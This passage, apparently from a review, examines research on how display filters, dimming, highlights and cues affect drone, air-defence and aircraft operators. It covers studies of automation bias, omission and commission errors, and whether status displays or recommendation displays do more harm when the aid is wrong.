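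The case against selection also depends on designers knowing the constraints. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that designers cannot build the hierarchy without this knowledge, and that noisy sensors make readings deviate from the expected balance even when nothing is wrong. Designers of a power plant display can use the conservation laws that govern water and heat, but no such equation can reveal a missing truck on a battlefield, where enemy commanders also try to act unpredictably. The argument for showing every constraint is therefore much stronger for a power plant than for a drone operator's map.

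Because their attention is limited, operators can miss changes that happen in full view, which is a reason not to show them everything in either setting. Drawing relations as shapes makes them easier to see, but a large plant has many of them. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that attempts to apply ecological interface design raised several usability concerns.

None of these replies shows how a filter could recognise that an unlisted event has made a hidden item important. They support filtering where the events are well known or where showing everything would overwhelm the operator. In other situations, a designer can still reduce clutter by keeping the high-level constraints visible and letting operators call up the details.

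Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, take this middle course in a display for fighter pilots who manage several drones. Planning software proposes missions, and the pilot monitors the current plan or chooses between alternatives. The researchers worked with military pilots to build an abstraction hierarchy for a mission plan. The top level is the expected chance of success. The second is how well the plan meets its objectives and how risky it is. The third includes timing, resource use and the danger to each group of aircraft. These three levels are always on the screen, while details such as engine status and weapon performance appear only on request.

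In one example, the current plan has a 40% chance of success, a risk level of 80%, and objectives that are only 60% met. A red icon shows that the pilot's own drones are in danger. Icons are grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Clicking on the timing icon opens a schedule of each drone's tasks.

This display reduces clutter without taking information away, but it provides less protection against unforeseen events than the water balance. An operator can check the balance against three separate readings, whereas the pilot sees a success rate that the planning software has calculated. If a missile site is missing from the software's data, the danger icon may stay grey, and the pilot would have little reason to open the details. Ernst and colleagues report that airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately in earlier simulations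 of the same design approach, but fighter pilots had not yet evaluated this display.

### Learning relevance from drone operators

GiCoMAF, Zak and colleagues' filter for the drone operator's map, learns from examples instead of relying on a designer's list. It rates each symbol separately because hiding whole layers works badly. If only one of 30 civilian trucks matters, a layer filter must show the operator either all 30 or none.

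Zak and colleagues divide the problem into three tiers. The first tier predicts whether the operator will consider each symbol "very important", "important", "neutral" or "distracting". The neutral rating is for unimportant symbols that do no harm and that operators barely notice.

The second tier predicts which parts of the map interest the operator, because a symbol's importance depends on where it is. A neutral symbol next to the target may get in the way, but one farther out may be worth keeping in case the mission moves toward it. Zak and colleagues call this map of interest the field of relevance. They adapted it from the "field of safe travel", a 1938 description of the area in which a driver can safely steer, which changes as the car moves. Each square of the map gets a probability of lying in the operator's area of interest.

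The third tier sets how often the filter updates the map. Frequent updates could make symbols appear and vanish while the operator is reading them, and infrequent updates could leave the map out of date. Zak and colleagues treat this as a question about human cognition that they cannot answer from their training data, and leave it to a separate experiment that would also measure workload.

The training data came from 13 professional military drone operators who supported a simulated attack on an urban neighbourhood. The 12-minute mission condensed events that might take several hours in reality. At certain points the simulation paused, and the operators rated individual symbols and drew the area that interested them. The 88 scoring sessions produced 1,203 ratings, or about 14 per session, and 86 usable drawings.

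The ratings alone were not enough to build a model that would work in new situations, so the researchers also used a log of about 90,000 events, such as troop movements and exchanges of fire. From this they calculated 35 measures of the situation around each symbol, including its distance from the drone and the number of other symbols nearby. For the field of relevance, they divided the map into 9,016 squares, each 25 metres wide, and calculated 20 measures for each. They trained four types of model on data from ten of the operators and tested them on data from the other three.

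To predict symbol importance, Zak and colleagues chose XGBoost, a model that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its "sign error", which measures how often it classed a symbol that operators considered important as distracting, or the reverse, was 25.9%. The figure combines both errors, although hiding an important symbol is usually worse than showing a distracting one. Zak and colleagues consider the error reasonable for a model of human preferences with so little data, but it is high for a filter that hides symbols.

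XGBoost also gave the four ratings almost equal probabilities. Zak and colleagues measured this with entropy, which here is 0 when one rating has all the probability and 1 when all four are equally likely. XGBoost's entropy averaged 0.999 or higher for every rating it gave. Probabilities of 27%, 25%, 25% and 23% would produce about that value, so a tiny change in the situation could change a symbol's predicted rating from important to distracting. Another type of model, a random forest, gave less even probabilities and separated the ratings slightly better. But it made so few errors on the operators it was trained on that the researchers suspected it had memorised their answers.

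Choosing a model for the field of relevance was also difficult. The two model types with the lowest error on the three test operators barely distinguished one part of the map from another. If most squares lie outside the area of interest, a model can achieve a low error by giving nearly every square a low value. The researchers chose XGBoost again, partly by looking at the maps it produced. Two of the test operators also drew different areas at the same point in the mission.

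A filter needs a rule for combining the two predictions. One possible rule shows more symbols in areas of high interest, because operators may want detail there. Another shows fewer in those areas, to avoid distracting operators where they are concentrating. A third shows only important symbols, and only in the most relevant areas. The first rule would show a neutral symbol next to the target, the second would hide it, and the third would hide an important enemy unit approaching from outside the area of interest. Zak and colleagues proposed an experiment to compare all three rules with an unfiltered map.

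More operators and better models could reduce the prediction errors, but the ratings record what operators think they need, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. Suppose an operator does not realise that a truck is carrying civilians and rates its symbol as distracting. A model that correctly predicts this rating will hide the truck from the next operator, and the prediction will raise the model's accuracy score. Operators also gave their ratings during pauses in the mission, when they had time to consider each symbol.

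A better test of a symbol's relevance would be to run the same mission with and without it and see whether the symbol changes what the operator does and improves the result. This is close to what EVRI is meant to calculate. Testing every symbol this way would take far more missions than 13 operators could fly, and operators repeating a mission would know what was coming.

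## Experiments on displays that hide, dim or highlight

Researchers can test a filter as a whole by having people do the same task with and without it. In a simulation, they also know which items matter because they wrote the scenario, and they can time every response.

### Dimming aircraft that pose little threat

The best result for decluttering comes from *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005). In a simulated air-defence task, 27 experienced US Navy users watched a crowded airspace and took defensive action against aircraft that posed a significant threat. An algorithm continuously rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25% compared with a display without decluttering, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed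 version.

Dimming helped most with threats in more peripheral locations. Stress narrows attention toward the centre of gaze, so a busy operator is most likely to miss these threats.

Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be significant threats, so the gain was in speed. Users also spot-checked the algorithm's ratings instead of simply trusting them, which the researchers considered appropriate. The 25% gain includes the time these checks took. The conference version of the study, by St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004), also reports that dimming increased the attention users paid to threats.

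The value of a 25% gain depends on the situation. If a response normally takes 40 seconds (an invented figure), the gain saves 10 seconds. An aircraft flying at 560 miles an hour covers about a mile and a half in that time, which could matter a great deal if it is 10 miles from the ship and very little if it is 100 miles away.

The gain may also depend on how many aircraft the algorithm dims. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an air-defence experiment designed partly to compare a medium cutoff with a high one. A cutoff that dims more aircraft also dims more real threats, so a result for one setting may not hold for another.

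### Dimming compared with hiding

A calculation shows why dimming can speed up a search and how it differs from hiding. Suppose a display holds 50 aircraft, one of which is a threat, and the operator examines them one at a time in random order. A filter rates 20 aircraft as the most threatening and either dims or hides the other 30. With dimming, the operator examines the 20 bright aircraft first, then the dimmed ones. The table gives the average number of aircraft the operator examines before finding the threat, counting the threat itself.

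| Display | Filter picked out the threat | Filter did not pick out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Other 30 dimmed | 10.5 | 35.5 |
| Other 30 hidden | 10.5 | Never found |

If the filter picks out the threat nine times in ten, an operator with the dimmed display examines 13 aircraft on average, about half as many as with no filter. Hiding the other aircraft makes the search just as quick when the filter is right, but the operator misses the threat one time in ten. Dimming shortens the search as long as the filter picks out the threat more than 40% of the time, the rate expected from choosing 20 aircraft at random.

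The calculation assumes that operators check the dimmed aircraft when the bright ones turn out to be harmless. The Navy users' spot checks suggest that experienced people do some of this checking. An operator who stopped checking the dimmed aircraft would get the results in the last row of the table even with a dimmed display. The calculation also ignores the fact that dimmed symbols, unlike hidden ones, take up space and can obscure what is underneath.

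The Navy experiment compared dimming with no decluttering, so it doesn't show whether hiding would have worked better or worse. Some of the evidence on filters that remove items comes from GiCoMAF, the drone-map filter. Its developers had not decided how often it should update the map, and *Towards enhancement of unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) operators' situation awareness* (2020) describes a test of two update rates. Operators had better situation awareness and a more manageable workload with the higher rate. At those rates, an out-of-date map therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than symbols appearing and vanishing, though an even faster rate might be distracting.

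In 2022, Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad tested the filter with former military drone operators, who used two versions of it and an unfiltered map. The filter lowered their workload, especially as they grew tired, but doubts remained about its effect on situation awareness. Zak and colleagues had warned when they built the filter that automatic filtering could reduce operators' awareness, particularly of the items it leaves out. The workload result can't resolve these doubts, because an operator with fewer symbols to read would report less work even if some of the missing ones were important.

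A filter may help only when operators are short of time or energy. In *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) worked with the Swedish defence company Saab to test an interface for radar operators with and without an adaptive filter, under low and high workload. Under low workload, performance and situation awareness were similar with both versions, and participants felt more in control without the filter. Under high workload, all three were better with the filter.

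This pattern makes sense if filtering helps by saving time. An operator who can read everything on the screen gains little from a shorter list and loses the chance to check what the filter removed. The finding supports a filter that operators switch on when they are busy, although they would then have to decide when to use it just when they have the least time. Hallenberg and Palmgren made the filter's choices by hand instead of building a working AI, so their test shows what a filter might achieve if its choices were as good as its designers'.

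Hiding items is less drastic if the operator can bring them back, but looking for them takes time. St. John and Smallman describe an earlier experiment with a display like those in air defence, in which people found information faster when they could see it without clicking. Making the information easier to take in, such as by showing it as a graphic, gave a separate improvement.

They also summarise an experiment on supervising a mission, in which participants learned much of what was happening from team members' messages. After an interruption, participants answered questions about what they had missed. One display showed every message on the map. Another kept messages off the map until the participant selected them from a row of icons that gave the sender, time and topic. A third, which showed new messages on the map and hid older ones until the participant asked for them, worked better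 than either. The time since a message arrived is a crude measure of relevance, but it suited people catching up after an interruption. St. John and Smallman think that hiding messages until people ask for them may be better during continuous monitoring, when other tasks compete for attention.

### Highlighting fewer, better-chosen items

A badly chosen highlight can waste the operator's attention even though it hides nothing. In *Evaluation of Simulated Recognition Aids for Human Sensemaking in Applied Surveillance Scenarios*, Frame, Maresca and colleagues (2024) showed novices and intelligence analysts overhead videos of simulated compounds. Small globes hovered over the items each aid picked out. One aid marked every person and vehicle, imitating Project Maven, an algorithm that directs analysts' attention to both. The other marked only the essential elements of information, the details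 an analyst would need to understand what was happening.

Participants identified more of the essential elements when the globes marked them, but marking all people and vehicles brought no such improvement. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, point out that the selective aid marked fewer items overall but included less obvious ones, such as weapons and gas canisters. The two aids therefore differed in both what they marked and how much, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

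Neither aid improved what Frame and colleagues call sensemaking, which they measured by asking participants to predict events and identify signs of them. The selective globes seem to have helped people see what was present, but not work out what it meant or what would happen next. For example, an analyst might notice a canister with the help of a globe but not realise what someone plans to do with it.

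A highlight can also give too little information about the item it marks. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John review an experiment in which undergraduates watched 13 or 40 aircraft on a naval display and reported the most threatening changes, such as a turn toward their own ship. They occasionally had to leave the display to do mental arithmetic for a minute. Participants with no aid correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes.

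Adding a table that listed each change in words, with the time it happened, improved performance. Also putting a red circle around each changed aircraft on the map brought no further improvement. The circles all looked the same, so they didn't show which aircraft to check first, and they cluttered the map. Like the red triangles in the other aircraft study, they showed where something had happened but not what it was.

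### Cues for changes the operator has not looked at

A system that tracks an operator's eyes can show salience cues only for changes the operator appears to have missed. Jei and colleagues built one for a simulated command centre and tested it on 25 people, mostly students in military training. Each played a mission commander protecting a political convoy crossing hostile territory. Three computer-simulated operators controlled drones that searched for enemy missiles, and a strike team destroyed the missiles the drones found. The commander could stop the convoy, change its route or reassign the drones.

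An eye tracker sat in front of the main map, one of three 70-inch screens. If the commander did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within 3 seconds, the system displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. If the commander was already looking at the right area, the system gave no alert.

Everyone completed one mission with the cues and one without, and about half did the one without first. Half of the 100-point score depended on how much of the convoy's "health" remained at the end, 35% on the time taken and 15% on reporting late strikes, which destroyed a missile site only after the convoy had reached the danger area.

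Overall, scores were significantly higher with the cues, but the gain appeared only in people who had done the unaided mission first (p < 0.001). Those who began with the cues scored about the same on both missions (p = 0.77). Practice is one likely reason. If a beginner with no cues scored 60, and the cues and having done one mission each added 6 points, the scores would be those in the first two rows of the table.

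| Invented assumption | Order | Score without cues | Score with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and cues each add 6 | Unaided mission first | 60 | 72 |
| Practice and cues each add 6 | Aided mission first | 66 | 66 |
| Only practice helps | Unaided mission first | 60 | 66 |
| Only practice helps | Aided mission first | 66 | 60 |

If only practice had helped, the people who began with the cues should have done worse on their aided mission. They did not, so the results look more like the first two rows, in which the cues have a real effect. But the same pattern would appear if the cues helped only people who already knew the task. An experiment that trained everyone and then gave half the cues would separate the effect of the cues from that of practice. Jei and colleagues also recommend comparing separate groups.

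The cues did not clearly make commanders decide faster. Each mission included two interruptions, after which the commander had to make a decision. For complex decisions, where several actions were possible but one was best, the median time to act was 11 seconds without the cues and 7 seconds with them. For simple decisions, it was 4 seconds without them and 5 seconds with them. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the cues helped, it was probably by improving what commanders did during the rest of the mission.

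The scoring may have slightly favoured the cues. One cue was a red box that flashed around late strikes on the timeline, and commanders earned points for reporting late strikes. A commander could therefore have gained some of the extra score by reporting the strikes the box marked, without protecting the convoy any better.

The eye-tracking results are also weak evidence. Commanders spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar when they had the cues, a median of 13 seconds compared with 19. Jei and colleagues suggest this was because the convoy was in trouble less often and needed less checking. But only two of their 16 comparisons, which covered four measures of gaze in four parts of the display, reached the usual threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about one.

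In interviews, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that information people are not conscious of can still influence their decisions. A simpler explanation is that participants saw the messages but did not realise these were what made the two missions different, since nobody had told them which mission had the cues. One participant described seeing a message about a destroyed drone, then checking the map to see whether it had been in a critical area, as the cue's designers intended.

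Even with better eye-tracking equipment, the system couldn't help operators who look straight at a change and miss it, as people did in simulated air traffic control, because it withholds a cue when the operator is looking at the right place. It also followed only what happened at the main map, where it showed its cues, so a commander who had turned to another screen could miss them. Jei and colleagues were testing added sounds for that situation.

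### Lists of changes and instant replay

An operator returning from an interruption needs to know what happened in the meantime. In the aircraft study, replay let people watch the events they had missed, whereas the change table, called CHEX (Change History Explicit), listed what the computer had detected. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, so people did not have to search for it.

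St. John and colleagues timed how long participants took to report a change correctly, excluding time when the screen was blank. Smallman and St. John give the share of changes that each group detected.

| Display | Changes detected | Time to report a change that happened on screen | Time to report a change that happened during an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60% | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
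| Instant replay | 60% | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Change table | 100% | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Replay gave people a second chance to see the changes but did not make the changes easier to notice. At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute interruption lasts 6 seconds. Each of the longer interruptions contained five or six significant changes, so viewers had to spot about one a second among some 50 moving aircraft. They also could not follow the current situation while watching the replay.

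The finding that replay slowed people down is less certain than the finding that it didn't help them. The delay was statistically significant in an analysis that separated easy changes from hard ones, but in a simpler comparison of average times, only the table differed significantly from the other displays. The easy changes were aircraft crossing one of three distance rings around the ship, which people could infer from the current picture because an aircraft just inside a ring has probably just crossed it. Hard changes, such as a sudden drop in altitude, are difficult to infer this way, and the displays differed more on them. People with the table reported easy and hard changes equally fast.

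Another version of replay added the red triangles and the pops, and detection rose to nearly 80%. But the triangles disappeared when the replay ended, and people using this version missed more changes than people whose triangles stayed on the map until they had reported the change. The designers had removed the triangles to reduce clutter, but this hid information that people still needed.

The earlier experiment with undergraduates also favoured the linked table. On the crowded display of 40 aircraft, it improved the speed of identifying changes by 80% over no aid and by 40% over the red circles. Unlike the plain table, the linked one also let people sort by aircraft or type of change, so the experiment doesn't show how much the linking and the sorting each contributed.

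The table had an advantage in the replay experiment that it would lack on a real ship. Participants had to report significant changes, and the table listed those same changes as the computer detected them, so they could report every one by working down the list. A real operator would also have to decide which changes called for action, and might care about one that the designers had not defined as significant. The result is good evidence that people can use an accurate list quickly, but it doesn't show how well they would cope with an incomplete one.

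### Liking a display and doing well with it

Nearly everyone in the Navy experiment preferred the dimmed display, and it made them faster. But preference and performance don't always match, as instant replay shows. Participants kept using replay about 30 times in each of the three sessions, although there were only five interruptions to catch up on. People whose replay included the red triangles used it even more, about 40 to 46 times a session.

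Heavy use of replay does not prove that people preferred it to the alternatives, because each participant had only one kind of aid and replay users never saw the table. They may have pressed the button because they knew they were missing things and had no other help. Their heavy use does show that three sessions of practice were not enough for them to discover that replay helped them little.

People also misjudge how well they can manage alone. In the undergraduate experiment, self-rated confidence fell by 26% from before the task to after it among those with no aid, and rose among those who used the linked table. Too many operators are therefore likely to say they don't need help if they are asked before they have done the task without it.

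St. John and colleagues report that, in their experience, many human factors professionals made the same mistake of expecting replay to be useful. They call the underlying belief "naïve realism", the assumption that a display works best when it looks like the real thing. Replay looks more like the actual events than a table of text does. Some established design principles encourage this belief by recommending that displays resemble what they represent.

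Complaints can still reveal problems that a performance test misses. St. John and Smallman rated the small pop-up that announces a new email as low in clutter, yet they found it "inordinately distracting" themselves. They attributed this to most email being much less important than the work it interrupts. Such annoyance may mean that a filter is showing too many items that nobody needs. Opinions may also indicate when a filter is helping. In the radar test, participants' sense of control rose and fell with the workload in much the same way as the filter's benefit, so they complained about losing control in quiet periods, when the filter was doing little for them.

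### Simulated tasks, small samples and reliable filters

Researchers can pack a simulation with events to measure many responses in a short time. The aircraft study had about 36 significant changes in each 15-minute session, or one every 25 seconds. An operator on a real watch may wait hours for one. Aids that help people keep up with rapid events may be less useful against boredom, and operators who find nothing wrong with dimmed aircraft for weeks may stop checking them.

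The experiments also differed in who took part. The Navy experiment used experienced people, but members of the public and undergraduates tested the change tables, and the commanders in the eye-tracking study had an average age of 22. Experts know where to look, so a filter could help them less, but they may also be better at spotting its mistakes.

Small samples matter less when the effect is very large. With about seven people per display, as in the aircraft study, an experiment is likely to detect an effect only if it is more than one and a half times the usual spread between people. The gap between 17 seconds with no aid and 1 second with the table is large enough to be convincing, but a gap of a few seconds between replay and no aid is much less so. Because only large differences can reach statistical significance in a sample this small, those that do also tend to overstate the true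 effect.

An experiment of realistic size is likely to miss a rare failure. Suppose a filter hides a decisive item in one of every 1,000 missions. If 27 operators each flew 10 missions, there would be about a 76% chance that the failure never occurred, and the filter would look safe. A service that flew 10,000 missions a year could expect about ten such failures a year.

Several of these experiments also used filters that could hardly make mistakes, because the researchers chose the items themselves or the computer had exact data on every simulated aircraft. To find out how operators behave when a filter leaves out something important, researchers have to make the filter fail on purpose.

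## Experiments in which the filter is wrong

An aid that alerts operators can fail by giving no prompt when something needs a response, or by giving a wrong prompt. Automation bias leads people to go along with the aid in both cases. An omission error occurs when someone misses an event because the aid did not flag it. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Wrongly hiding an item can cause omission errors, while wrong highlights and recommendations can cause commission errors.

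### Missing what the aid missed

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that compared a simulated flying task with and without an aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, they had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a waypoint. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press, but it gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

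| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. Students without the aid had no wrong prompts to follow.)

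Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong prompts. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still had the higher total, because they gained about 11 events when the aid was right and lost about 6 when it was wrong. But the total counts every event equally. If the 12 events on which the aid failed had mattered about twice as much as the others, the advantage would have disappeared. The events an aid misses could easily matter that much in real operations, because they are likely to include the unforeseen events that Vicente and Rasmussen blame for the worst industrial accidents.

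Students with the aid did not find the task easier, and they followed the moving target no better than students without it. The aid therefore seems to have reduced their monitoring without freeing much attention for anything else.

Students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overconfidence in it does not explain their errors. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who made more errors were more likely to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map.

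Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

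Pilots may not know afterwards that they failed to check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been present. Asking operators later whether they checked may give the wrong answer, so researchers need to record what operators look at.

### What a cue does to everything around it

An aid can cause omission errors even if it removes nothing from view and never makes a mistake. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight soldiers and eight civilians searched for camouflaged targets in hilly terrain shown on three walls of a small room. They wore glasses that imitated a helmet display. For some targets, an arrow on the display showed which way to turn, and a marker appeared once the target was in view.

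Half of the land mines had an arrow pointing to them and half did not, so they gave the cleanest test of the arrow's effect. People found the mines with arrows much faster, with no reliable difference in accuracy.

On a tenth of the trials, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which never had an arrow. It stood out from the background more than the other targets, and participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else. It was always close to either a soldier, which never had an arrow, or a tank, which always did. Participants found 72% of the devices near soldiers but only 53% of those near tanks. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, because the cue narrows attention to the object it marks.

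Tunnelling may not explain the whole difference. Participants could report only one object per trial, so those who followed the arrow quickly to a tank had less time to come across the device. Tanks and soldiers also look different, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the arrow. But an operator who stops searching because a cue has led to a target will still miss the more important one.

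The device was also easy to miss because it was rare. Because people expected soldiers, they found nearly all of them without help, but they missed more than a quarter of the devices even with no arrow to distract them. People found slightly more of the devices near soldiers when the display's symbols lined up with the terrain instead of staying in a fixed place on the display. The trend was the same near tanks but was not statistically significant.

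More recent experiments show that people follow wrong cues, but give weaker evidence that cues make people miss other targets. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested several kinds of cue in an augmented reality headset. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The kind of cue that helped most when it was right was also the kind people followed most blindly when it was wrong.

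*Enhancing visual search performance* reports three experiments, using a desktop screen, an augmented reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. Cues made searching more efficient in all three, but people again followed wrong cues. With the headset, which has a narrow field of view, combining a cue for the general direction with one for the exact location helped most, but also made people slightly more likely to follow cues blindly. There was only a trend toward missing a less expected, high-priority target that had no cue.

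### How reliability affects checking

If people check less because an aid is usually right, they should check more when it often fails. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), a follow-up by Yeh and Wickens, supports this. Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues helped less with the targets they marked, but they also drew less attention away from unexpected targets.

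A better filter can be safer overall even if its operators check it less, so reduced checking is not in itself a reason to make a filter worse. Suppose one filter hides a decisive item in 10 of every 100 missions. Its operators know this, so they check often and find 6 of the 10 items, missing 4. A better filter hides a decisive item in only 1 of every 100 missions, but its operators check so rarely that they find only one hidden item in ten. They miss 0.9 items per 100 missions. In this invented example, the better filter hides a tenth as many items, but its operators miss about a quarter as many, because each hidden item is much more likely to go unnoticed.

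The type of failure also affects how operators respond. Frequent false alarms make them slower to act on alerts, while frequent misses make them watch the raw data themselves, which takes attention from their other tasks. Changing a filter's threshold therefore changes how operators use it as well as what it shows them.

These experiments probably overestimate how much operators would check a good filter in daily use. The students' aid failed on 12% of events, and cues in the other experiments were wrong on 17% or 25% of trials. Researchers need frequent failures to get enough data, but an operator might use a good filter for months without seeing one. However, real operators have more to lose from a mistake than students in an experiment, which may make them more careful.

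*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. This is a problem for filters because they seem to help most when operators are busy, as in Hallenberg and Palmgren's radar test.

### Status displays and recommendation displays

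The theory of information value does not settle whether a system should describe the situation or tell the operator what to do. Cummings and colleagues divide the work a system can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A status display takes over some of the analysis, while a recommendation display also takes over the choice of action. Three well-known experiments compared the two kinds of display when the system was wrong.

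In *Status and Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them in a simulated air-defence task. Status information and recommendations both helped when they were right, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots whose aircraft collect ice in flight. Ice can form on the wings or the tail, and the two can call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can lead a pilot to make the problem worse. Pilots also have trouble making the diagnosis themselves. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed 386 regional airline pilots while developing an automatic icing detector and found that 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots cannot see the tail and may see little at night.

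In the experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a recommendation display that told them how to respond. The information was right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates for the two displays combined:

| Information | Stall rate |
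|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Right | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

If the aid had been right on 70% of approaches, and pilots had stalled on 18% of those and 89% of the rest, they would have stalled on about 39% of all approaches, more often than pilots without an aid. At these rates, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. The true figure could differ, because pilots might check a more reliable aid less.

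Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001) tested status displays and recommendation displays with pilots dealing with icing. Pilots who got wrong information from either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The wrong information did more harm when it came from a recommendation display, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

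Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Participants matched friendly units with enemy targets, using aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. When the 80% aids were wrong, those that gave recommendations reduced accuracy more than those that gave status information. This fits the finding that people check an aid less when it is more reliable.

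Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information in all three experiments. One likely reason is that an operator with a status display still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the information does not match the situation. For example, a pilot told that the ice is on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft is handling, while a pilot told only what to do with the controls has to infer the diagnosis before checking it.

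This advantage may not extend to missing information, because a hidden item gives the operator nothing to compare with other evidence.

Recommendations can still be the better choice when time is short. Bragg and colleagues suggest using them for urgent problems such as a stall, even though some will be wrong. They suggest status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have severe consequences. Time limits can also make checking impossible. Cummings and colleagues describe an automatic mode of the Patriot missile system that gives operators about 15 seconds to veto a launch, too little time to rule out a false target.

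*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency on a Qantas airliner in 2010. An engine broke apart after take-off, and debris damaged many other systems. The alerting system listed actions for one fault after another and often instructed the crew to repeat actions, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew eventually set the list aside and worked out which systems still functioned. Only then could they plan the landing, which they completed successfully. The case shows how separate recommendations can become unhelpful when many faults occur together, though a single emergency cannot show that a status display would have led the crew to a plan sooner.

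Singh and colleagues (2025) likewise advise that AI aids in computer security show evidence instead of recommendations. Their long-term study, discussed in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), followed analysts who used language models in a working security centre. The analysts used the models mainly to make sense of events and gather context, and made the final decisions themselves. The study describes how analysts chose to work but does not test how they would have responded to wrong recommendations.

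### Getting operators to check

Telling operators to check the aid is the simplest remedy, but it did little in Skitka's second experiment. The 144 students did the same simulated flying task, half of the crews with one member and half with two. Some students were told that they could check the aid's prompts, some that they must, and some that people tend to make omission and commission errors and how to avoid both. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every prompt.

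Only the lesson about errors made a significant difference. Students who had it followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 for those who learned only that they could check. The lesson did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense because a missing prompt, unlike a wrong one, gives people no reason to look at the relevant gauge. To catch omissions, they would have to keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was meant to reduce.

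Working in pairs did not reduce either type of error. The second student was supposed to help watch for events but also had multiplication problems to solve. A second person with nothing else to do might catch more, but would add more labour than the filter is likely to save.

Another option is to make people accountable for their decisions, but in the study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots feel more accountable.

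The lesson in Skitka's experiment only described failures to students. A simulator could let operators experience a failure and then show them what they had missed, without adding any work during real operations except the extra checking it encourages.

### Keeping hidden items within reach

Dimming items instead of hiding them lets operators spot-check them, as the Navy users did, but operators can still miss items that are on the screen. People missed the nuclear device 47% of the time when it was near a cued tank, even though it was in full view and stood out from the terrain. A dimmed symbol would be harder to notice. Operators also still have to check the dimmed items, although they can put this off until they have time.

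A display could also state what it has left out and why, for example "30 aircraft hidden because they are more than 100 miles away". An operator who knows that one of those aircraft carries a long-range missile could see that the rule is wrong for this situation. Reading one line takes little effort, while reading a list of every hidden aircraft would take up most of the effort the filter saved.

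None of the cueing or icing experiments tested such a notice. Skitka's "Verify" prompt suggests that an unchanging message would have little effect. A notice might work better if it appeared only when the filter hid something unusual, but the filter would have to recognise that the item was unusual.

### Telling operators when to doubt the aid

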